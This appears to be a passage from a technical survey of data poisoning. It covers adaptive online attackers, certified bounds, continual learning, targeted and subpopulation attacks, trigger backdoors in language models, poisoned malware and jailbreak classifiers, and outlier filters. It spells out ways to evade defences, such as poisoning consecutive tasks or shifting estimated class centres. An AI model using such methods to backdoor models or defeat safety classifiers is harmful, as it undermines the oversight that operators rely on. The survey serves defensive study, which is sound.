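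Their attacker knew the entire stream in advance. Strictly speaking, this attacker is static, but it can compute every future state of the model because it knows every clean example, so it would gain nothing by observing the model. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows future data. Their attacker sees the current model and the data so far, and guesses at future data by sampling from past data. It plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again, a method engineers also use to control chemical plants and cars.

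In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of numbers, around −1 and 1, and the attacker tried to push the estimates to −3 and 3. The attacker aimed to minimise a penalty that combined the distance from those targets with the size of the changes to the data. The penalty was 3,643 with no attack, 1,265 for an attacker that watched the model and planned 100 steps ahead, and 1,256 for one with perfect foresight. The planning attacker made large changes early on to move the model quickly, then smaller ones to hold it in place. In tests on ten real datasets, planning matched perfect foresight on the seven where the team was able to plan 80 steps ahead.

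A greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step, incurred a cost of 3,372 in the first test and did little better than no attack on the real data. This is partly because a poison point in the logistic regression tests affects the model only at the next step, so an attacker who counts only the current step has almost no reason to change anything. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, gave the greedy attacker a weighted estimate of the next step's damage, and with the right weight it did nearly as well as an attacker with perfect foresight.

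They also solved a simple case exactly, in which the attacker moves every label a fraction a of the way from the true value to the one a target model would give. With large batches, a linear learner settles the same fraction a of the way from the true model to the target, as the scalar model predicts when every task is shifted. If the attacker faces a penalty C for changing labels, the best choice is a = 1/(1 + C). If the target is the exact opposite of the true classifier, the learned parameters are (1 − 2a) times the true ones, so the decision boundary does not move until a reaches one half, where accuracy drops from 100% to zero. An operator who tracked only accuracy would not detect the attack before that point.

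Small batches help a greedy attacker. At C = 1 the learner settles 50% of the way to the target with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with single examples. The attacker can see each example before deciding how far to change its label, and concentrates its changes on the examples that move the model most.

### An upper limit that covers every strategy

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives a certificate against an attacker who sees every past data point and every state of the model. Certificates against static attackers do not cover an attacker who observes the model.

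Each arriving point comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ν and is otherwise clean. The attacker can choose any point from a fixed set but can't choose when their points arrive, so this setup excludes a planned burst of poison at the end of the stream. The attacker tries to maximize the long-run average of some measure of damage, such as the model's error.

This is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing repeated choices in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Here the state is the model's parameters and the action is the poison point. Finding the best strategy exactly is usually out of reach, because there are infinitely many states. An upper limit is easier to get:

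1. Pick any function h of the parameters that stays bounded.
2. For each state w and poison point z, add the damage at w to the expected change in h over the next update. Call the sum the score.
3. Let B be the largest score for any state and any allowed poison point.
4. Over a long run, the changes in h add up to its last value minus its first. Divided by the number of steps, that tends to zero.
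5. The long-run average damage therefore equals the average score, which cannot exceed B.

The argument holds for any attacker strategy, because each step adds at most B however far ahead the attacker plans. The paper proves the same result using linear programming duality. The limit is valid for any h, but how low it is depends on the choice of h. The team restricted h to quadratic functions, for which a computer can find both the maximum in step 3 and the best coefficients.

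The first application is estimating a mean, where the update is the scalar one with a data point z in place of the task's optimum, and the damage is the squared distance from the clean mean. The certificate is simple to work out by hand if every clean point is 0 and poison can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. With h(w) = Aw², the score is

w² − Aw² + A[(1 − γ)²w² + 2νγ(1 − γ)wz + νγ²z²].

The worst z is 1 or −1, whichever has the sign of w. If A is large enough, the score then has a maximum over w, and the operator chooses A to minimize it. For ν = γ = 0.1, the best A is about 8.1, and the bound on the average squared displacement is 0.0180. The true worst case is 0.1² + 0.069², or 0.0147. After taking square roots, the certificate is 0.134 and the worst attack reaches 0.121. With γ = 0.01 the two values are 0.104 and 0.102, and both approach ν as γ shrinks. The gap at larger steps comes entirely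 from the choice of a quadratic h, and adding a multiple of |w| to h removes it.

The paper's theorem for this case allows many dimensions and noisy clean data. As printed, one of its conditions has a sign error, so no h can satisfy that condition. The theorem for classifiers has the right sign.

The team also tried to defend mean estimation by adding random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on ten simulated data distributions with 20 features, tested it on 50 others and reported much lower error than without it. This result is hard to reconcile with the setting, because an attacker who sees the parameters and the data can work out the noise, subtract it, and run whatever attack would have been best without it. The noise then adds its own variance to the same damage, so it can only raise the worst-case error. The reported gain probably reflects the attack used in the simulation.

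### The certificate for linear classifiers

For classifiers, let z again be an input multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, with length at most 1. The hinge loss is 1 − w·z if that is positive and zero otherwise, so an input that the model classifies correctly with a score of at least 1 has no loss. With a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², each update is

- new w = (1 − γλ)w + γz, if w·z is at most 1
- new w = (1 − γλ)w, otherwise.

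Each update shrinks the old parameters by a fraction γλ, so the model mostly reflects the last 1/(γλ) or so points. As long as every point still contributes its z to the update, the parameters settle on average at (average z)/λ. Poison can then move the average parameters by up to 2ν/λ. This equals the single-retraining bound 2νG/λ with G = 1, and again does not depend on the step size.

The condition on w·z gives an advantage to an attacker who can watch the model. A static attacker's points stop having any effect once the model fits them, while an adaptive attacker can switch to a point that still moves the model. The condition also complicates the certificate. The team computed one limit for the case where the poison point has an effect and another for the case where it has none, and took the larger. For each clean point, they replaced the yes-or-no variable for whether it still moves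 the model with a number between 0 and 1. They also replaced products of unknowns with linear bounds. The result is still a valid upper limit, but each simplification can raise it.

The certificate limits the average hinge loss on clean inputs. A misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so a certificate of 0.2 means that the model misclassifies at most 20% of clean inputs on average. A model that has learned nothing, with w = 0, has a loss of exactly 1, so a certificate above 1 guarantees nothing about accuracy. The loss cannot exceed 1 + 1/λ in any case, because the length of w never exceeds 1/λ.

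The team tested pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with ν from 1% to 5%. They used a pretrained network to reduce each image to 30 features and trained only the linear classifier on top. They chose the step size γ (between 0.00005 and 0.005) and the penalty λ (between 0.003 and 0.06) from a grid of 25 combinations, minimising the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate on other pairs of classes from the same dataset. For the MNIST digits 1 and 7, for example, they tuned on 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 3 and 8, and 0 and 6.

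They then ran three attacks. One flipped the label of an existing point. The other two adjusted a random point to raise the loss, one in a single step and the other in several. The strongest attack stayed below the certificate at every ν.

A further test used HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of chatbot answers. Developers use such ratings, some of which may come from hostile raters, to train a reward model that scores a language model's answers during training. The reward model in this test was a linear function of 30 features from BERT, an older language model, and predicted ratings for helpfulness and correctness. Badly chosen settings gave higher certificates and also let the attacks do more damage, so the certificate is useful for ranking settings even if the bound is loose.

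The experiments don't show how close the worst possible attack comes to the certificate. The simplifications raise the certificate. The attacks are also weak, since all three choose each point without planning ahead, and Zhang and colleagues found that planning matters. Short test streams may also widen the gap between the attacks' measured effect and the certificate. Across the grid, 1/(γλ) ranges from about 3,300 to 6.7 million points, while the training data for MNIST 1 and 7 has only about 13,000 images. If the test streams were about that long, many of the models would have been far from the long-run state that the certificate describes.

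A larger penalty λ lowers the average shift and the ceiling on the loss, but limits how well the model fits clean data. A smaller step size γ reduces fluctuations around the average shift and slows the attack, so it may look like a strong defence in a short test without changing the average shift.

### When a continual learner can still converge

In continual learning, an operator trains one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier ones. A common method penalizes moving away from the previous model, so that the new task does not erase what the model learned before. In one dimension with a squared loss, this method is again the scalar update, with γ = 1/(1 + H), where H is the penalty strength. A penalty of 9 gives a step of 0.1.

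Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when some choice of penalties can guarantee that the model's error falls to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows. They call an attack frequent if the number of attacked tasks grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if it stays fixed. An attack is unbounded if M, the average squared change the attacker may make to a task, grows at least as fast as T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. It is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, and non-shifted if they are random with an average of zero.

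| Frequency | Size of changes | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence with a check on updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a robust penalty |

The proof for frequent shifted attacks uses the scalar model to show that no sequence of penalties can avoid both the attacker's shift and a lasting initial error. Suppose the attacker shifts every task by s, and the operator may choose a different step γ_t for each task. After T tasks, the starting model's weight is the product of the factors (1 − γ_t). If this product tends to zero, the model converges to s. If it does not, part of the initial error remains, even without an attack.

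Even without a guarantee of convergence, the error does not keep growing. It does not vanish either, because the model stops where the shifted data puts it. If the attacker shifts only a share ν of the tasks, the model's average displacement is νs. If the operator sets γ_t = 1/t, which amounts to averaging all the tasks, the model even converges, but to the wrong place. With ν = 0.1 and s = 1, the average displacement is 0.1, and the standard deviation around it is 0.03 after 100 tasks and 0.003 after 10,000.

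Unlimited drift needs something more, such as changes that grow without limit or a target that moves ahead with the model:

| Attack on the scalar model with a fixed step γ | Long-run average displacement |
|---|---|
| 10% of tasks have their optimum at 1 | 0.1 |
| 10% of tasks have their optimum 1 ahead of the current model | 0.111 |
| All tasks have their optimum at 1 | 1 |
| All tasks have their optimum 1 ahead of the current model | Grows by γ per task, without limit |

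For non-shifted attacks the average displacement is zero, so only the variance matters. If the attacker adds random changes with variance M to every task, the final variance is at least M/T, and the operator reaches that minimum by weighting all tasks equally. As T grows, the minimum goes to zero if M is fixed and stays constant if M grows in proportion to T. A fixed step γ leaves a variance of γM/(2 − γ) however long the operator waits, so convergence requires a step that keeps shrinking. As with Kloft and Laskov's detector that keeps every point, a shrinking step makes the model ever slower to follow real change. The convergence results avoid this problem by assuming that the right answer is the same for all tasks.

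The non-shifted case also favors the defender. With the same budget M, an attacker could shift every task by √M and keep the model displaced by √M permanently. Random changes displace it by about √(M/T) after T tasks, which is a tenth as much when T is 100. An attacker with frequent access has little reason to use random changes unless the shift would expose the attack.

### Comparing consecutive updates

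For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a task-to-task check. The obvious test would be to reject any task that moves the model unusually far, but a large move is ambiguous. The new task may be poisoned, or it may be a clean task pulling back a model that earlier poison had displaced. The check removes the effect of the model's past. In the scalar case it works like this:

1. The latest update is γ(z_t − w_(t−1)), where z_t is the optimum of task t.
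2. The update before it was γ(z_(t−1) − w_(t−2)).
3. Subtract (1 − γ) times the earlier update from the later one. The old model cancels and leaves γ(z_t − z_(t−1)).
4. Divide by γ. The score is the distance between the optima of the last two tasks.

If the score is too high, one of the two tasks is probably poisoned, but the operator can't tell which, so the method discards both and restores the model from before them. For models with many parameters, the method also needs matrices that describe the curvature of each task's loss, and the operator has to store information from three consecutive tasks.

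The paper proves convergence for linear regression with a threshold that holds for any noise distribution. In the scalar case, the threshold is σ√(2T/p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each task's optimum, T is the number of tasks, and p is the chance of any false alarm during the run. For 100 tasks and p = 5%, this is 63σ. If the noise is known to be normal, about 5σ is enough. An attack just below the general threshold can shift a task by an amount proportional to √T. Averaging over T tasks reduces its effect to roughly the order of 1/√T, so K such attacks leave a squared error proportional to K²/T. As T grows, this error vanishes if K is fixed, but not if K is a fixed share of T.

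The check can miss consecutive poisoned tasks, as the scalar version shows. Two poisoned tasks in a row with the same shift have the same optimum, so the second scores close to zero. In the algorithm as listed, the operator also has no stored pair to compare immediately after going back to an earlier model, and admits the next task without a score. If an attacker poisons three consecutive tasks identically, the check rejects the first, the second enters unchecked, and the third matches the second. The next clean task then looks suspicious, so the operator discards it together with the third and returns to a model that already contains the second. This works for a shift of any size. The convergence proof covers how a poisoned task affects the next score, but not an attacker who poisons the next task to match.

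Comparing each new task with the last accepted one would catch the whole run, but it would also reject every task after a genuine, lasting change in the data. Kloft and Laskov's limit on false alarms has the same trade-off.

Hu and Duan split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, into 100 tasks of 500 images each. For CIFAR-10 they trained a small network from scratch, and for CIFAR-100 they trained only a linear layer on features from a pretrained network. The attacker poisoned 10 tasks chosen at random, so three poisoned tasks in a row were unlikely. The check flagged a task when its score exceeded 2.5 times the average score of the previous five tasks. It caught every attack, including those on CIFAR-100, where accuracy stayed close to that of a model without an attack and so gave little sign of the poisoning.

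The attack on CIFAR-100, however, added 10 to each of 768 features of every training example in the poisoned tasks, which moves each example by a distance of 277. The result shows that the check works against very large changes, but not how well it would work against changes near the threshold.

### A penalty for frequent, random changes

When the attacker poisons nearly every task, a check that rejects suspicious tasks would reject almost all the data. For bounded, non-shifted attacks of this kind, Hu and Duan change the penalty instead. A task's data may be informative about some of the directions in which the model can move and contain almost no information about others. In those other directions, small changes to the labels can move the model a long way. An attacker who can make only limited changes does best to concentrate them all on the most sensitive direction.

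The usual penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes movement in directions that earlier tasks were informative about. The robust version increases the penalty in the sensitive directions until they are all equally sensitive, so the attacker gains nothing by concentrating on one. Among these directions, the step is proportional to the square root of how informative the data is about each, so a direction with 100 times as much information as another gets a step ten times as large. The remaining directions keep the penalty they would have without an attack.

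Under EWC, the least informative direction determines the attack's contribution to the error. Under the robust penalty, a weighted average over the protected directions determines it instead. Both contributions shrink in proportion to 1/T, so the robust penalty improves on EWC by a constant factor. The proof covers only the special case in which the protected directions and their shares of the error stay the same over time.

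In a simulation with eight directions and ten tasks, the robust penalty gave a lower error than EWC. On CIFAR-100, with an attack on every task, it also learned faster and lost less accuracy. The team compared both with iCaRL, which stores a few examples of each class to mix into later tasks. iCaRL did better than plain EWC when the attacker shifted only 10 tasks, because the stored clean examples diluted the poison. Under the frequent attack it did much worse than either penalty, because it has no penalty to keep the model near its previous parameters when the attacker targets its most sensitive directions.

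## Small regions that a small fraction can move

The limits so far apply to the model as a whole. They bound how far its centre or parameters can move, or how many clean inputs it gets wrong on average. An attacker may care only about one malware family or a single file. If the classifier is flexible enough to treat those inputs separately, poisoning can change how it labels them while its accuracy elsewhere stays the same.

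### The attacker's local share

Suppose a spam filter trains on 10,000 clean messages, and 100 of them are examples of one parcel-delivery scam, all correctly labelled spam. An attacker adds 101 messages of the same kind, labelled legitimate. The attacker supplied 1% of the training data but just over half of the examples of this scam. A filter that goes by the majority label among similar messages now lets the scam through. If the scam makes up 1% of incoming mail, the filter's overall error rises by only one percentage point.

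If a region of input space holds a share q of the clean data and all the poison falls there, the ratio of poisoned to clean data in that region is the overall ratio divided by q.

| Region's share of the clean data | Local share of poison, ν = 0.1% | ν = 1% | ν = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 99.1% |

Kearns and Li's limit still holds. With 1% of the training data poisoned, it allows about 1% of added error, and the attacker has concentrated all of that error in one region.

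The bound for regularised training also holds here. An example is logistic regression with one feature per region, equal to 1 for inputs in that region and 0 otherwise, so that each region has its own weight. With λ = 0.1 and 1% poison, the parameters can move by at most 0.2. But a region with a share q = 1% of the clean data has a weight of only about q/(2λ) = 0.05 before poisoning, because the penalty keeps a weight small when few examples fall in its region. The poison moves this weight by slightly more than 0.05, to just below zero, and the region changes class. Every other weight shrinks by about 1% and keeps its sign.

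A local shift also lasts longer if the operator updates the model from its previous parameters. With a step of 0.01, the one-number model in the previous section lost half of any shift after 69 clean updates. If each new point updates only the weight of its own region, a region that receives 1% of the clean stream loses half of a shift only after about 6,900 clean points arrive across all regions.

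*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) introduced attacks on naturally occurring groups of inputs and proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop them. The experiments in *Fragile Giants* (2024) set the amount of poison relative to the size of the targeted group instead of the whole dataset. A group's vulnerability depends on more than its size. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that earlier tests on ten groups in a census dataset found accuracy losses differing by as much as 44%, and it confirms the pattern with more groups and stronger attacks. When the classes are well separated, a group's position relative to the other data matters most.

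The attacker can also choose where to put the poison after learning which input matters. If the clean data falls into 100 regions of 1% each, an attacker with slightly more than 1% of the training data can flip any one of them, but only one at a time. The average error is then only 1%, but the attacker can cause an error on any input they choose. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved a general version of this in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. If an attacker knows the test input and can change a constant fraction of the training examples, the expected error on such inputs can approach 100%, even for linear classifiers. If the number of changed examples grows more slowly than the dataset, a learner exists that still gets most inputs right and can certify its individual predictions. In their experiments, more accurate models such as convolutional networks tended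 to be more vulnerable, and two common forms of regularisation did not help.

### Why some inputs are easier to move than others

Xu and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of the attack varies between individual CIFAR-10 images. Their attacker replaced 1% of the training images with almost identical versions that kept their correct labels, aiming to make the retrained network put a chosen test image into a chosen wrong class. They paired each of 100 plane images with each of the nine wrong classes and ran eight trials per pair. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the pairs, and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

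To predict which images were hard to move, they trained 100 networks on clean data for 40 passes each and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly across all the passes. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 plane images classified correctly least often and 47% of the time on the 50 classified correctly most often. A network's confidence at the end of training did not predict how hard an image was to move. In one comparison, two groups of planes both had an average final confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded on 47% of one group and 91% of the other.

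The difference is clearest when the attacker has little poison. These are the success rates for images of dogs:

| Adversarial fraction ν | Images that clean networks usually got right | Images that they often got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% |

Poisoning a larger share of the training data does not always make an attack much more successful. In another test, on ten hard images, raising the share from 1% to 5% raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

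These comparisons use images with extreme scores. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between an image's score and the attack's success was only −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the relationship was sometimes reversed. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of the images scored as hard and 25% of those scored as easy. Xu and colleagues think the networks learned too little from 500 images per class for their training history to be informative.

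The score also ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance:

1. Start from the clean model's parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the target image, using the attacker's label for it.
3. Move the parameters against this gradient in a single step, and find the smallest step size at which the model gives the attacker's label.

For logistic regression, this distance is s(1 + e^−s)/‖x‖² when the clean model gives the input x a score of size s on the correct side. When ‖x‖ = 1, the distance is 1.37 at a score of 1 and 3.15 at a score of 3. It grows with the margin, and the margin also determined which inputs the bound for a single retraining protected.

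They then estimated the poison needed by applying the reachability threshold of Lu and colleagues to the parameters at the end of the step. The average estimates ranged from 0.04% to 0.34% of the training data, well below the 1% that the attacker had. Changing the image's label might take less poison than estimated, because the threshold covers only those particular parameters.

For each of the ten true classes, the team compared the wrong class that was easiest to induce with the one that was hardest. The distance and the estimated amount of poison each ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes. But the differences are small compared with the variation between images. For planes, the average distances were 0.119 and 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. An operator could use these measures to decide which inputs to watch, but not to conclude that any one input is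 safe.

### Counting the labels that must change

An operator might prefer to know exactly how few training labels an attacker must change to get the wrong verdict on one input. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied this number for linear classifiers in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*. They defined it as the fewest labels that must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels after the flips and gives the target input the attacker's class. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard even though a proposed attack is easy to check.

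Their proof uses a problem already known to be hard, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a network that touches every link:

1. Each node becomes a training example with a feature of its own and a negative label.
2. Each link becomes a positive example. It has the features of its two nodes and one extra feature that all links share.
3. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants a negative verdict on it.
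4. The extra feature must then count as negative. A link's example can stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, so that node's label must flip.
5. Flipping a link's own label never saves anything, since flipping one of its nodes would do the same job. The smallest attack therefore flips the smallest set of nodes that touches every link.

Gupta and colleagues instead calculate upper and lower limits on the exact number. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target with the attacker's label, train a linear classifier and count the original examples it gets wrong, since flipping those labels is enough for the attack to succeed. For the lower limit, they split the data into parts small enough to solve exactly and add up the answers. They do this for 15 datasets, then retrain classifiers on the flipped labels to see how often the target gets the attacker's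 label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower limit | Average upper limit | Targets that changed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (0 or 4) | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 (0.8%) | 17% |
| Essay scoring, BERT features | 11,678 | 0 | 351 (3.0%) | 22% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 (3.2%) | 33% |
| Emotion in text, BERT features | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 (18%) | 97% |
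| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 (32%) | 93% |

For one handwritten 0, flipping two training labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the data and classify the digit as a 4. The lower and upper limits on the number of flips needed are usually far apart. The average lower limit was below one label for 11 of the 15 datasets, so for most targets the method cannot rule out an attack that flips very few labels.

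Even a large lower limit does not certify that an input is safe when the classifier is trained in the usual way. Because the classifier must fit every label, the count includes examples that a linear classifier would have got wrong anyway, which probably explains much of the 32% for loans. If ordinary training on clean data already misclassifies the target, the attacker needs no flips. Other methods, such as voting over separate parts of the data, do give certificates for single inputs.

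### When the fraction is the wrong measure

The attacker's share of the training data is a sensible guide to the damage to a model's overall performance. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that if the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, a small adversarial fraction ν moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ν. They also proved that the loss on clean data generally rises in proportion to ν², because it is flat at its minimum. Under these conditions, 0.1% poison does a hundredth as much damage as 1%. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the damage still followed a power of the poisoned share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare, extreme examples in the data break the smoothness assumption.

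The number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share if the attacker wants the model to misbehave only when an input contains a particular mark, known as a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks meant to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, and 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

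They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to one model's results implies that the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rises only from about 30 to 34 over that range. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

The arithmetic for small regions suggests why. Clean data almost never contains the trigger, so q is close to zero and nearly all the examples in that region are poison, however large the dataset is. In the model with one weight per region, any amount of poison would then decide the region's class. Real models need some minimum number of examples to learn the pattern. The positive result of Gao and colleagues for small numbers of changed examples is consistent with this, because their guarantee covers inputs drawn from the clean distribution, and inputs with a trigger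 are not drawn from it.

Classifiers have the same weakness if attackers can mark their own inputs, as spammers and malware authors can. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), several simple classifiers misclassified 97% to 100% of images marked with a trigger, while their accuracy on clean MNIST digits changed by at most 1.2 percentage points. With 5% poison, logistic regression misclassified 98.6% of marked digits, and its accuracy on clean digits did not fall. A linear classifier can do this because it has separate weights for features that rarely appear in clean data.

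Inputs without a trigger fall in regions that contain clean data, so the attacker needs more poison as the operator collects more similar clean examples. Souly and colleagues' result therefore does not show that 250 poisoned messages could make a large spam filter pass ordinary spam.

Even with a trigger, the minimum number of poisoned examples differs between tasks. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of language models that operate software tools, a hidden behaviour never took hold in fine-tuning runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) found an early version of the effect in models that learn to match related inputs. Success stayed almost constant as the training set changed size, except with 75 poisoned examples among more than a million. A fixed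 percentage is no more reliable as a measure. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), some attacks became weaker and others stronger when the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images with poison kept at 1%.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all carrying a white patch and mislabelled as 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The network then misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. When they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%, although the poisoned share of the training data had fallen sharply.

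They explain this with a regression model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose every poisoned example has a strong feature of size 3 (the kind of digit) and a weak one of size 1 (the patch), and the model must output 1. With a slight penalty on the weights, training relies mostly on the strong feature, and the patch alone produces an output of only about 0.1. Adding clean examples that have the strong feature and a target output of 0 pushes that feature's weight to about 0, so the patch alone then produces an output of about 1. In the earlier models, clean data always pulled the boundary back because it lay in the region that the attacker wanted to move. Here it lies outside that region and helps the model learn the trigger.

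Later clean training can still weaken a hidden behaviour in a model that keeps its previous parameters. Souly and colleagues found that continued fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In another test, about 100 examples that directly contradicted the unwanted behaviour cut the rate to below 30%. Neural networks share parameters between regions, so clean data from other regions has some effect, but examples that contradict the behaviour weaken it much faster.

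### Poisoned security classifiers

Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, tested what happens when modified malware enters a classifier's training data. They assumed that a separate detector labels new files, so any malware that fools it enters the training data labelled as harmless. In their first dataset, 26.1% of the modified malware evaded the classifier when no modified files were in its training data, and 92.8% did when modified files labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of that data. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of malware it catches with the share of its alerts that are correct, stayed at 0.996 because the team measured it on a test set with no added malware. An operator who monitored only that score would not have noticed the increase in evasion.

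The same files can help if they are labeled correctly. When all the labels were correct, or only 10% were wrong, adding modified malware generally lowered the evasion rate. When 20% or more were wrong, adding it raised the rate at every amount of poison tested, from 0.1% to 20% of the training data. In a second, more varied dataset, the rate was already 72.9% without poison, and 20% to 30% of the labels could be wrong before retraining did harm.

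An attacker may need much less poison against a malware detector than the local majority needed in the parcel-scam example, because operators set malware detectors to avoid false alarms. If a detector flags a file only when it is at least 90% sure, wrong labels on just over 10% of the examples in a region can be enough to let similar files through. The attacker then needs overall odds of only q/9. This may explain why so few wrong labels did harm, though Košťál and Jureček did not test it. Their results cover one retraining, and the same tools made the test files and the poison. The first dataset also contains many similar files, so the jump to 92.8% may overstate the danger elsewhere.

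Yang and colleagues poisoned a Windows malware classifier without falsifying any labels, by adding harmless files that carried the attacker's pattern to its training data. After retraining with 100 such files, 0.3% of the training data, all malware with the pattern got past the classifier, but the pattern had been just as effective before any poisoning. Smaller changes to the files better show what poisoning adds. With the smallest change they tested, the success rate rose from 78% without poison to 86% with 1,000 poisoned files.

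In their setting, the malware also has to avoid the list of unusual files that a drift detector sends to analysts, and more poison sometimes lowered the attacker's overall success. One type of detector uses an autoencoder and measures how far each file lies from the average harmless one. As poisoned files accumulated, the autoencoder had to tell them apart and pushed files with the pattern further out. In one configuration, their average distance doubled as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, which had more room to represent the files, the distance did not grow.

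Classifiers that detect jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around an AI system's safety rules, face a similar risk. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training data could make a repeatedly updated classifier flag harmless inputs of a kind the attacker chose.

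## Filtering and robust training within each retraining

The bound for a single regularised retraining was 2νG/λ, where ν is the attacker's share of the training data and G is the most that one example can pull on the parameters. Filters lower ν by removing poison before training, and limit where the surviving poison can lie. Robust training methods lower G. With voting, the operator trains many models on separate parts of the data, so each poisoned point can affect only one of them.

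### Removing points far from their class centre

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two filters for binary classification. The sphere filter removes every point that lies too far from the centre of its labelled class. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two class centres. They applied both filters, with thresholds that removed about 30% of the clean data, then trained a linear support vector machine on the remaining points.

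Their certificate limits the loss that any attack can cause:

1. If the training set is large and the model suitably regularised, the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. No loss is negative, so the clean loss is at most the clean loss plus the odds times the average loss on the surviving poison.
3. Training finds the parameters that minimise this sum. The minimum cannot exceed the value at any other parameters w, and that value is at most the clean loss at w plus the odds times the largest loss that any point inside the filter can have at w.
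4. The operator searches for the w that makes this limit lowest.

Suppose some w has a clean loss of 0.05, and no point that passes the filter has a loss above 1.5 at w. With odds of 3%, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. With the hinge loss, this also limits the error rate to 9.5%. If the filter lets through points with a loss of 20, the limit rises to 0.65 and is of little use.

Collecting the worst point found at each step of the search also produces an attack. On the image data, this attack's training loss nearly reached the certified upper limit. The filter in these tests used the true class centres. When the poison equalled 30% of the clean data, no attack tested raised the error above 4% on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 or on images of dogs and fish, and the certificates guaranteed errors of at most 7% and 10% respectively. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or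 negative, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of irrelevant features. The review data has 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. A sphere wide enough to admit ordinary reviews has to allow for variation in all these words, and an attacker can use the same distance on the words that matter. The two class centres are also close together, so the filters admit points well on the wrong side of the boundary. In the digit data the classes are far apart, so a point that passes the filter cannot be far on the wrong side.

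An operator usually has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. If the clean centre of a class is at 0 and a share ν of that class is poison at distance p, the estimated centre is νp. The poison passes a sphere filter of radius r around that centre if p − νp is at most r. The attacker can therefore place the poison as far out as r/(1 − ν), which moves the centre by r × ν/(1 − ν). The attacker reaches this limit in one retraining, rather than the many needed against Kloft and Laskov's detector, because the filter and the model learn from the same poisoned batch.

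If all the poison goes into one of two equal classes, overall odds of 3% become 6% within that class, and its centre moves by at most 0.06 radii. Overall odds of 30% become 60%, and the centre can move by 0.6 radii. The experiments followed this pattern. With estimated centres, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets at odds up to 5%. At 30%, their attack raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison moved a centre far enough to rotate the slab, which then let through points that the original slab would have removed.

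### Attacks that pass the filters

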